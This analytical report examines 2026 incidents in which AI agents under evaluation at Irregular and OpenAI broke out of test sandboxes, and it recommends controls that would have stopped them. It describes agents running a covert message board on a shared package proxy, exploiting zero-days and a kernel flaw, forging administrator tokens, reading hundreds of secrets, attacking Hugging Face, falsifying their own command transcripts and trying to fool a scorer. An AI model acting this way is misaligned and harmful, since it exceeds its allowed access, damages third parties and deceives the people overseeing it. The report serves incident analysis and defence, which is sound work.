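These rates don't predict how often a model would attack real systems. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the environment, or the people and companies in it, as fake. Anthropic still thinks it is a problem if models consider aggressive actions acceptable whenever they believe they are in a simulation, because they may not be able to tell a simulation from the real world.

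Some outside commentators attribute the incidents mainly to the contractor. Constantin calls the case a matter of managing suppliers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. This explains well how models from four laboratories reached real companies, but not why Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company while Opus 4.7 carried on. The open network made the attacks possible, and the models' behaviour affected how far they went. Although the Gemini and Opus 4.7 cases were not a controlled comparison, Anthropic's reruns also support the conclusion that the models' behaviour mattered.

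### One fault or several

In its August account, Irregular wrote that all the public disclosures referred to the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that they were "not materially separate incidents". It focused on the scenario with the unlucky company name and did not say how many incidents there had been.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He saw a contradiction with a later passage in which Irregular linked internet access to many incidents at several organisations. That passage may refer to the wider industry, including tests Irregular did not run, so this part of his criticism is not decisive.

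Anthropic's disclosures are a bigger problem for Irregular's account. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and the January incident came from a fourth. The models also got online in different ways: Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, Mythos 5 used credentials from inside its exercise, and the research model went through its target machines. A single faulty scenario could not explain all of this, but a single missing control around the whole environment could, and Lahav's November account fits that reading.

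The matching name was a separate mistake. Irregular blamed human oversight, but also said that the real domain was not widely known and that its initial review had not found the connection. Elsewhere it warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward read these as three different explanations: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and bad timing. He argued that only one could be the real cause and that Irregular had not said which. The first two seem compatible, since a hurried check could easily miss an obscure website. The third matters more, because Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking names would help only if the domain had become a problem after the engineers chose the name.

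Rechecking names is worthwhile, but it can't replace a network block. Blocking outbound access would have kept every model from reaching the real company, however well known it was. A unique name would not have stopped Mythos 5 or the research model while access was open, because neither was misled by a matching name.

Irregular had complained about noisy logs, but Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that a testing company should have solved that problem before selling its services. Woodward said that without dates, named owners for the repairs or measurable goals, outsiders could not check any of Irregular's claims. He also thought that Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems could mislead readers, because its customers are the AI laboratories, not the companies that the models attacked.

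The account as it now stands says that Irregular made sure the affected third parties were notified. One of The Record's criticisms, that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified them, therefore does not apply to it.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the industry had to learn from the case. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called blocking internet access during a test a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought testers probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's description fits this fault better, because an ordinary network block and a connection test would have dealt with it. Fredrikson's point applies more to tests that need some internet access, where the tester must decide which connections to allow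 and recognise when a model misuses them.

According to Semafor, Irregular initially cut off internet access for all the models it tested and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them. Anthropic resumed outside testing in August under new rules for its partners. Nevo told Globes in September that Irregular had finished its analysis and had lost no clients. By early November, Irregular had not given a date for the white paper on safe testing that it had promised in August.

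## One shared login on a package server: OpenAI, April to July 2026

Irregular's test machines could connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's research sandboxes were better isolated, but from May to July 2026 agents inside them repeatedly got online through a server that OpenAI had installed so that the sandboxes wouldn't need direct connections. The agents left each other notes on the server, then took control of it, and then went through it to break into Hugging Face. The server's software did have zero-days, which OpenAI's account emphasizes most, but several of the steps didn't need one.

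### Why so many sandboxes shared a package proxy

OpenAI ran both training and tests in a service that gave each run its own container. It wanted agents to have a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It pointed the containers to internal copies of the public package registries, including the Artifactory proxy, made by the software company JFrog, partly to make installations more reliable. Some workloads could also read internet content through a separate service, WebCache, under central rules.

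The shared proxy connected the sandboxes to one another, which OpenAI had not intended. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity. This rarely matters in an ordinary company, where the users are colleagues who want to share packages, but the users in OpenAI's tests were agents that were supposed to work alone.

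### Notes that needed no exploit

The earliest known sign of trouble is a file that an agent wrote to the proxy on 20 April. OpenAI lists the file in a table of events but doesn't explain it, and starts its narrative on 8 May. That day, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

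Four days later, another agent could not get a protein database file it needed. It thought an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on the proxy asking for it. From 13 May onwards, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

None of this required a software flaw. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install packages, and the login also let them store files. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew this. OpenAI's table lists the shared logins as "reader" credentials, while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to "an upload credential left behind". The failure was a misconfiguration if OpenAI believed that the login could only read, or excess privilege if it knew that the login could write.

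A separate login for each run would have shown which run wrote a note and let staff cut off that run alone, but it would not have kept agents from reading each other's notes. To prevent that, OpenAI needed to give each run its own storage, or at least remove write access. Write access is hard to remove because a package proxy stores new material whenever someone requests a package it doesn't have. The agents' later message board, in July, relied on this automatic storage and needed only permission to install packages.

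By 26 May, agents had made the proxy fetch outside pages for them, which the agent of 8 May had failed to do. They used a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a user make a server send requests to addresses its owner did not intend, and relied partly on information from the message board. The sandboxes still had no direct connection to the internet. A firewall that let the proxy connect only to approved package registries would have blocked most of the requests for outside pages, whatever flaw the agents used.

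Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. In June, agents used the flaw to reach the proxy's internal interface, and they began exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server.

### From a shared login to administrator rights

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights through the shared login. They used an old function for renewing access tokens, the temporary credentials that a program presents instead of a password. Artifactory did not properly check the signature on a forged token and issued a valid administrator token in return.

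OpenAI calls this a novel vulnerability, and JFrog's records support that. JFrog describes a matching flaw, CVE-2026-65616, in which faulty checking of renewal tokens let ordinary users obtain an administrator's token. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the fix came out on 15 July, so OpenAI could not have installed it in June.

The agents could exploit the zero-day only because of two ordinary faults. The exploit required a valid login, which the shared account provided. It also required access to the renewal function, which a sandbox that only installs packages has little use for. OpenAI blocked that function in early July as part of its repair and kept using Artifactory. It could presumably have blocked the function before the attack, without knowing about the flaw.

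Within 25 minutes, agents created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins, small programs that extend Artifactory, and by 29 June they were using one to run commands on the server. An alert for every new administrator account would have exposed the takeover on the first evening. Restricting plugins would have limited what the agents could do with administrator rights. In September, JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default and described the change as security hardening.

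### The alert of 27 June and the repair

The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A scan may have seemed normal for a hacking test, but the test didn't include a message board between agents that should have been isolated, or a route through a shared server. Checking the server's list of administrators should also have revealed the two accounts from the previous evening. Responders didn't find evidence of the takeover until 5 July.

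Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July because the agents had overloaded the server. Staff discovered the takeover while restoring it, when they noticed an unauthorised account, unknown plugins and changed settings. If the agents had sent less traffic, the takeover might have lasted longer.

OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the token function and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

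These were sensible repairs for the attack of 26 June, but sandboxes could still reach a shared server that could itself reach the internet, which was what had made the attack useful. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The missing control was a rule about whom to tell, which would have taken almost no effort to add. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

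### The restart and the next way out

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that it launched tens of thousands of agents, and that the earliest runs they examined began around 21:00 UTC. Shortly after midnight, about three hours after those runs began, an agent got past the restored boundary and reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

OpenAI says that the agents used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July, so the new restrictions blocked some requests but not all. JFrog has since published six flaws that could make Artifactory send unintended requests, each in a different feature. With a firewall around the server, a team needs to know only which destinations to allow, instead of having to know about every such feature and block each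 one.

Agents restarted the message board the same day. They could no longer use the old shared login, but they found they could create folders on the server and write messages in the folder names. One agent noted that it could browse Artifactory "without auth" (without logging in). OpenAI's table also lists agents using the server anonymously on 8 July and obtaining anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, on 9 July.

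JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could combine several of the flaws it fixed in July into a critical attack if the Anonymous Access setting is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI does not say whether it had turned the setting on. If it had, that was an ordinary misconfiguration that in effect gave everybody the same account, because the server would answer without a login. Another possible explanation is a flaw, also listed by JFrog, that could give out anonymous tokens even with the setting off.

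The rebuild erased the old notes but did not undo what the model had learned. The internal research model that drove most of the attack had been trained while the first message board and the internet access existed. OpenAI's later review found that the model probed its surroundings more during part of its training because it was sometimes rewarded for doing so. A fault in a training sandbox can therefore keep causing trouble after the sandbox is repaired.

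On 9 July, two agents gained administrator rights in the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI does not identify the weakness they used. One of the agents, already outside its container, tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around the block by going through the Artifactory proxy.

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and in every case it was a small test. They did not see any agent succeed in editing a transcript afterwards, and the transcripts still showed the steps agents took to set up the substitution.

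On 13 July agents used another zero-day, in the proxy's handling of Ruby packages, to run their own code on the proxy. They stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and made themselves administrators again.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had got online ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

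### Which steps needed an unknown flaw

| Date | Step | Ordinary fault or zero-day | Control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Agents leave files and notes on the proxy | Ordinary: a shared login with the right to write | Separate storage for each run |
| 26 May | Agents make the proxy fetch outside pages | Probably a zero-day | A firewall that lets the proxy reach only approved registries |
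| 26 June | The shared login becomes an administrator's | Zero-day in an old function | Blocking functions that package installation does not need |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents add accounts and run plugins | Ordinary: excess features and no effective alert | An alert for each new administrator, and limits on plugins |
| 27 June | Staff let the run continue | Ordinary: a poor response to a real alert | A rule to stop any run that crosses its boundary |
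| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI repairs the proxy and restarts the tests | Ordinary: an incomplete repair | Restricting the proxy's internet access and testing it before the restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Zero-day | The same firewall |
| 13 July | Agents run code on the proxy and steal its signing key | Zero-day | Keeping the key off the server |

The flaw of 26 May is the hardest to classify. OpenAI describes the flaws that let agents out through Artifactory as zero-days but does not say which version it was running. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, a trade-press article, reports that OpenAI researchers had found at least three of the flaws that JFrog published on 27 July, including CVE-2026-65618, and that neither company had confirmed whether the agents used these flaws. JFrog says that CVE-2026-65618 affects only versions before 7.133.6, and by 27 July that series had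 reached 7.133.27. If the agents used this flaw in May, the failure might partly have been a missing patch, because a routine update might already have removed the flaw even though nobody had published it yet.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's figures suggest that the test itself pushed many agents towards the proxy. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. For 198 of them (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.

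If OpenAI counted each task once, the difference is enormous. The 198 unsolved tasks produced 93% of the discussed ones and the other 700 produced 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A "never solved" task is not necessarily impossible, and hard tasks also keep agents working for longer. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of having more time to look around. Agents may also have had more reason to ask for help with hard tasks.

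The true share of impossible tasks may be higher than 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies. The estimates probably differ because OpenAI counted correct answers, and an agent can sometimes get one in a way the task forbids.

Agents on the message board had found a way to calculate the answers. ExploitGym computes each flag from details of the task and a secret value. OpenAI's tests evidently used the default value, which is much like leaving a default password in place. Agents worked out the value from public material, and one agent checked the method against a real flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the calculated ones.

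They didn't do so, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would examine their methods. Much of the message board activity was an effort to fool a check that OpenAI had not installed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the agents' recorded reasoning better, since many of them already had a flag or thought their task had no legitimate solution.

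The spreadsheet and protein tasks in May were also impossible by accident. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all. This is easier for a fixed test with 898 tasks. Testers can remove or label the tasks that no model has ever solved, or give agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible. A way to give up worked well when Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents. Removing every unsolved task might also remove some that are only very hard, which are the ones that measure progress among the most capable models.

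### Unknown flaws or a bad design

JFrog's account supports OpenAI's emphasis on zero-days. JFrog argues that speed of repair now matters most in security, and says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The release dates don't fit that timeline well. If the first event was the takeover that responders discovered on 5 July, the fix for the token flaw was still ten days away. OpenAI had only blocked the vulnerable function, and agents got out through a different flaw on 8 July. JFrog may have given OpenAI private fixes or counted from a later event, but its account mentions neither.

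The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* concludes from OpenAI's early disclosures that the sandbox design was not the problem, since the agents exploited a proxy that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. This is reasonable if "sandbox" means only the container or virtual machine. But it leaves out another part of the design, the choice to let a hacking test share a server that had internet access.

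Engineers drawing up a list of approved destinations usually ask what data could leave through each one. GitLab (2026) argues that they should also ask what each destination can reach, because an agent that takes over an approved server also gets that server's connections. GitLab sells its own development software and has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI concedes much the same point in its report, which says that blocking direct internet access was insufficient when workloads could reach and exploit shared services that had other paths out.

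The number of flaws in Artifactory also supports the design explanation. JFrog published 43 security advisories for the product between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with eight in all of 2024. The last of the 43 described how someone with network access and no login could become an administrator under the default configuration. An operator who had installed every update available the day before that advisory was published would still have been exposed. Relying on the proxy as the only barrier between a hacking test and the internet was therefore unsafe, however quickly JFrog fixed the flaws.

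A firewall around the proxy would not have fully solved the problem either. Artifactory can fetch material from Hugging Face as well as from ordinary package registries, so the list of approved sites might have included Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked. An agent can also misuse an approved registry, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package on PyPI. For the hacking tests, it would have been safer to load the proxy with packages in advance and then disconnect it from the internet, although an agent could not then install anything that the testers had failed to foresee.

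Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Agents got out through a new flaw within hours of the tests resuming, which supports this view to some extent. But OpenAI had not yet tried the more basic controls. It had fixed one route through the proxy and left the proxy's general internet access in place, so the episode is poor evidence of how well a properly closed environment would have worked.

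Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of these controls. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Almost everything known about the shared login, the alert of 27 June and the repair therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is detailed and often unflattering, which makes it more credible, but it does not explain why staff let the run continue or why the rebuilt proxy kept its route to the internet. OpenAI cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory on 20 July, the day after agents took control of it again.

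## A known kernel flaw and keys left in storage: OpenAI, 19 July 2026

On Sunday 19 July, six days after agents had stolen the signing key of OpenAI's package proxy, agents took control of the proxy again and moved on into the company's research systems. OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, but they set off the alert that led the company to discover its models' role in the breach. In separate test runs, agents exploited two ordinary faults. The machine that hosted the proxy lacked a patch for a published kernel flaw, and the stolen key was still in storage that agents could read without logging in.

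### A flaw in the kernel that containers share

The kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, is an arithmetic mistake in the code that assembles outgoing packets for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Under certain conditions, the kernel sets aside too little memory for a packet and writes past the end of that memory, over some of its own records. A skilled attacker can build on this error to change any part of the kernel's memory. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), a bulletin from a major Linux supplier, warns that someone inside a container could use the flaw to become administrator of the host.

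A container can't prevent this, because it isolates a program only through rules that the kernel applies. These rules limit which files the program can open and which other programs it can see. But the program also has to send requests to the kernel, for example to use the network. If one of those requests lets an attacker rewrite the kernel's memory, the attacker can change the rules too. Red Hat says the attack also gets past SELinux, an additional set of access rules that the kernel applies.

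Extra layers of protection can still sometimes prevent an escape. Earlier in 2026, Red Hat described an attempt to break out of a container in its OpenShift product through a different kernel flaw, Copy-Fail. The tester became administrator inside the container almost immediately but never reached the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it protects more dependably against this kind of flaw.

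On 19 July, agents noticed that the kernel on their machine had a recent, public vulnerability. They downloaded an exploit for it, adapted it to the machine, and had full control of the host by 15:59 UTC.

The agents broke out of the proxy's own container, not a test sandbox. OpenAI doesn't explain how these agents came to be running code there, but agents had done so on 13 July through a flaw in the handling of Ruby packages, and responders didn't close that flaw until 20 July. OpenAI has since required all workloads in its research container service to run in small virtual machines. That protects the sandbox hosts, but a team that patched only those hosts would have missed the proxy's machine, so shared services that sandboxes can reach need the same care.

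### Fifteen days with a patch available

Several public records help date the exposure. Lee's *ipv6* (2026) contains the kernel fix. AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free version of Linux closely related to Red Hat's, warned its users before the flaw had a CVE number. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), lists the fixed versions of the standard kernel.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the attack |
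|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Lee dates the correction | 33 |
| 30 June | AlmaLinux warns that exploit code is public | 19 |
| 2 July | Red Hat releases its first corrected kernel | 17 |
| 4 July | The CVE record and corrected standard kernels come out | 15 |
| 14 July | Red Hat has released all its corrections | 5 |

The machine ran for 15 days, at best estimate, without a patch that was already available. The figure is inexact because OpenAI doesn't give the machine's Linux version or the date a corrected kernel became available for it. The machine was part of a cloud provider's managed Kubernetes service. The provider of such a service usually prepares new system images and the customer decides when to switch to them, so either could have caused the delay.

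The corrected kernels came out on 4 July, an American holiday and the day agents overloaded OpenAI's proxy. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy and had it running again early on 6 July. The rebuild would have been a good time to install a new kernel, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it rebuilt the host or only the software on it.

MITRE's record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high but not critical and may not have conveyed much urgency. The score is for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine and an attack that crosses no security boundary. If the scorers had counted the container as a boundary, the standard formula would have given 8.8. Agents under test can already run programs, so operators of test machines should treat a flaw of this kind as more urgent than its score suggests.

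Waiting for official confirmation of attacks to patch would have been worse. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used on 27 August, 39 days after the attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that CISA recommended patching by 30 August. SecurityWeek knew of no other attacks that used the flaw, so OpenAI's own agents may well have been the reason for the listing. OSG (2026), a consortium that supports research computing, notified its security contacts the day after the listing, eight weeks after the corrected kernels had come out.

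### The stolen key in the cache

Artifactory signs each user's token with a secret key and accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a token that grants administrator rights, and the server can't distinguish it from a real one. The operators have to replace the key, because if they only delete the intruder's accounts, the intruder can forge another token and create new accounts.

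The agents of 13 July had left the encrypted key in the proxy's cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Parts of the cache were open to anyone who could reach the server. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found what they needed there and made themselves administrators. OpenAI points out that they didn't have to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could create new credentials at any time.

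OpenAI had not cleaned up after the theft because it did not notice the theft when it happened. Its repair of 5 and 6 July came earlier. The more basic failure was therefore in detection, rather than a careless clean-up. Even so, requiring a login for the cache would have made the key harder to find, and emptying the cache between runs would have removed it.

The earlier message board had shown that agents could pass information through this storage. The signing key was more dangerous than a note because a later agent could use it without having to steal it again. Retiring the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would not have closed this route, because a different model found the key.

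OpenAI's investigation found that agents had also sent a signing key to an outside website, so emptying the cache would not have been enough once the theft was known. Only replacing the key makes every copy useless, including copies that investigators never find.

### From a worker's disk to 956 secrets

The agents soon gained access well beyond the package proxy. By 14:43 they had taken OpenAI's build system tokens from the disk of a worker machine. A build system automatically compiles, tests and often installs software, so it tends to need access to many other systems. Agents also used cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets in a central store of passwords and keys.

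The 956 secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the sensor credentials. Depending on their permissions, an intruder might have been able to disable sensors or send false data to the tool that had raised the alarm. No package server should need hundreds of secrets. Keeping secrets in one store is good practice because it avoids scattering keys across files, but a compromised identity can do more damage if it can read most of the store.

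An up-to-date kernel would not have protected the secrets, unless agents had already used the kernel exploit in a way that OpenAI's table of events omits. OpenAI describes the exploit first in its narrative and says that it let agents move through the connected systems. But in the table, agents read the secrets 76 minutes before they took over the host through the kernel. Keeping powerful tokens off the worker's disk and limiting what each credential could read would have done more to protect the secrets.

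Agents also became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. At 16:35 they created a privileged pod, a group of containers with broad rights over the machine it runs on, and tried to attach a copy of a worker's disk. This failed, but a second pod succeeded soon afterwards. Kubernetes's Baseline policy forbids privileged pods, but a cluster administrator can usually change or remove the policy.

Agents used the cloud credentials to set up public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. A firewall that only controls outgoing connections doesn't block this incoming traffic. OpenAI later blocked the creation of public load balancers.

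Around 17:00, an agent replaced the programs that handled connections to a live challenge container that other agents were also using. At 17:34, agents solved the intended challenge by writing an exploit for its target. Agents had controlled parts of the test's infrastructure that afternoon, so a correct answer was weak evidence of what a model could do under normal conditions.

### The response on 19 and 20 July

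The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, when the monitoring tool detected unusual requests from identities associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read the secrets, took over the host and created the privileged pods. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, although OpenAI doesn't offer that as an explanation.

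Staff handled this alert better than the one of 27 June, when they let the run continue. But the delay still mattered, because the worst event in OpenAI's table for that afternoon, the reading of the secrets, came two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Staff might have prevented it by pausing the tests while they investigated. If the alert had turned out to be false, they would have lost some test runs.

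In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI gives a creation time for only one of the accounts, which an agent created at 16:48 on 19 July and responders deleted about eight hours later. It is unclear how long the other 21 had existed, but there were so many that it seems nobody was regularly checking the list of administrators, even after the takeover in June.

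This time OpenAI did much more than repair the proxy. It reinstalled the worker machines that it knew agents had compromised, started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage, and removed Artifactory from the research container service. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved. On 29 July it found one more version of the model still running, with little traffic, which the company-wide response had missed.

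### Why test hosts fall behind on patches

A new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which ends whatever is running. Some of the Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins lasted more than a day. A laboratory that runs long tests around the clock therefore has to stop sending new work to a machine and wait for the old work to finish before restarting it.

Temporary protection can be just as awkward, because it may disable the sandboxes a test team wants to protect. For CVE-2026-53362, Red Hat and AlmaLinux suggested switching off a feature that lets ordinary users create their own isolated environments. Both warned that this would break rootless containers, which are otherwise a sensible precaution. AlmaLinux added that some sandboxes in build systems would also stop working.

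Containers also make it easy to misunderstand what has been updated, because they use the host's kernel. A team may rebuild its container images every night with the latest packages and still run them on an old kernel. If researchers maintain the images and another team maintains the hosts, each can reasonably believe that patching is under control. Vulnerability scanners help only if they cover the machine. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) warned that the university's scanner would detect the flaw only on computers that had the scanning software installed or that a network scan had found. Research machines set up for a single project are easy to leave out.

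Operators also have to deal with a large number of updates. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Linux 7.1.3*, announced one of the corrected kernels and said all users of that series "must upgrade", but he routinely uses this wording, so it doesn't help operators recognise an emergency. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.0*, wrote in April that AI tools were probably behind a steady stream of small kernel fixes, and that this might be the "new normal" for a while. Red Hat counted four major Linux flaws in roughly 14 days that gave ordinary users administrator rights. Restarting every machine for each flaw would have meant a restart every three or four days.

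Some reluctance to update is reasonable, because testers who want to compare a new model with last month's need to keep everything else the same. Newer software also isn't always safer. AlmaLinux 8 and 9 were not affected by this flaw because their older kernels did not contain the faulty code. These are good reasons to choose an older version that still receives security fixes, but they don't justify leaving a vulnerable one unpatched.

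Operators can also install one fix and miss another. The same mistake existed in the code for IPv4, the older addressing system, and later received its own identifier, CVE-2026-53366. In *Re*, a reply on a public security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) explained that developers fixed both versions at about the same time but only later recognised that the IPv4 one was exploitable. He advised suppliers who copy individual fixes into older kernels to check that they had both.

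### Flaws in the software that runs containers

Containers also depend on host software other than the kernel. Docker and Kubernetes usually start containers through a program called runc, and in November 2025 its maintainers published fixes for three flaws that could let a container break out. Many AI machines also have NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw in the toolkit, found by the security company Wiz, that could give a malicious container control of the host.

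These flaws are harder for an agent to exploit than the kernel flaw of 2026, because an attacker generally has to influence how a container starts, for instance by supplying the image it is made from. An agent that can only run commands in a container that is already running usually can't do that. Tests in which agents build and start their own containers are more exposed.

On 9 July, OpenAI's agents also used a zero-day in Artifactory to replace a trusted test image in its cache with one of their own. If the test system had started a new target from that image, it would have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had used the altered image. Even so, the attempt means a laboratory can't dismiss a flaw in its container software just because agents have no permission to start containers.

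### How AI changes the time available

Anyone can read the fix for an open-source program and work out the flaw it corrects. AlmaLinux warned that the public fix for CVE-2026-53362 was effectively a roadmap for attackers, because it had appeared before the suppliers' updates. Operators therefore need to install a fix before attackers develop a working exploit. There are good reasons to think that AI is shortening the time operators have, although the events of July are only partial evidence.

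Exploit code for this flaw was public two weeks after the date on Lee's correction. Operators had longer to patch CVE-2026-23111, an earlier kernel flaw that also allowed container escapes. According to The Hacker News (2026), developers corrected it on 5 February, one security company published a working reproduction in April, and another published a full explanation on 8 June. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and none of these accounts attributes the exploits to AI.

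A published exploit often fails on a machine with a different kernel version or different settings, and adapting it used to take a specialist. AlmaLinux described the first public exploit for CVE-2026-53362 as deliberately incomplete, presumably to slow attackers down. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents identified the flaw, found an exploit and made it work on a machine that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI doesn't say which version of the exploit they downloaded or how long they needed. In the Trail of Bits trial a few weeks later, a model also escaped through recently published kernel flaws. Operators can no longer count on public exploits being hard to adapt.

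Public warnings may also come too late. The flaw's finders announced it on the mailing list a day after the attack, after a third party had already published an exploit. On 23 July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison told its staff that no one had reported an attack that used the flaw. OpenAI's agents had used it four days earlier, but the public did not learn of this until late August.

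## Leaked tokens and a test server without a login, July 2026

After OpenAI's agents got online through the shared package proxy, they found several credentials that strangers had left in public and a useful server that anyone could access without a login. The agents used what they found to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They then found more secrets on Hugging Face's own servers, many of which granted such broad access that the agents could use each one to get others.

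### What strangers had left open

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens had write access, so anyone who held one could upload and change files as its owner. The agent checked the tokens and posted them on the agents' message board. OpenAI doesn't say who put them in the dataset. The owners may have published them by accident, or somebody may have collected text that contained them.

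An expiry date would have made old tokens useless, and a read-only token would not have let the agents upload anything. Hugging Face was also well placed to catch the leak, because it had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset. But removing the tokens might only have slowed the agents down, since they could have tried to register their own account. Anthropic's Mythos 5 needed most of a session to register one at PyPI.

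The second find was a login for a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where customers store software packages and container images. Agents found it on 9 July in an archive of a public paste site, where people post snippets of text. OpenAI doesn't say who posted it. The login let the agents add files to one customer's repository, and they uploaded their first image 45 minutes after finding it. For four days they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack code. Replacing the password after the leak would have shut them out. Deleting the original post might not have helped, because the archive kept a copy.

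The third was an application on Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' programs. It used the name of CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and ran code that people submitted for scoring. Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that an unknown third party had set up the application and that it had an entry point the original CyberGym lacks (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

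OpenAI says the application required no login, although its table of events mentions a CyberGym key that agents shared on 9 July. The key may have belonged to another part of the application. Either way, agents became administrators inside the customer's container and used it as a base for the whole campaign. Modal said that its isolation held, which is plausible because the agents needed only a computer with an internet connection, and the container already gave them that without breaking out.

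The server ran submitted code, so it was itself a test sandbox, and it had much the same fault as Irregular's. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, unless the shared key could also be used to log in. Blocking outbound access would have prevented even someone who had taken over the server from using it to reach other systems.

### Why the workers held secrets, and how they disclosed them

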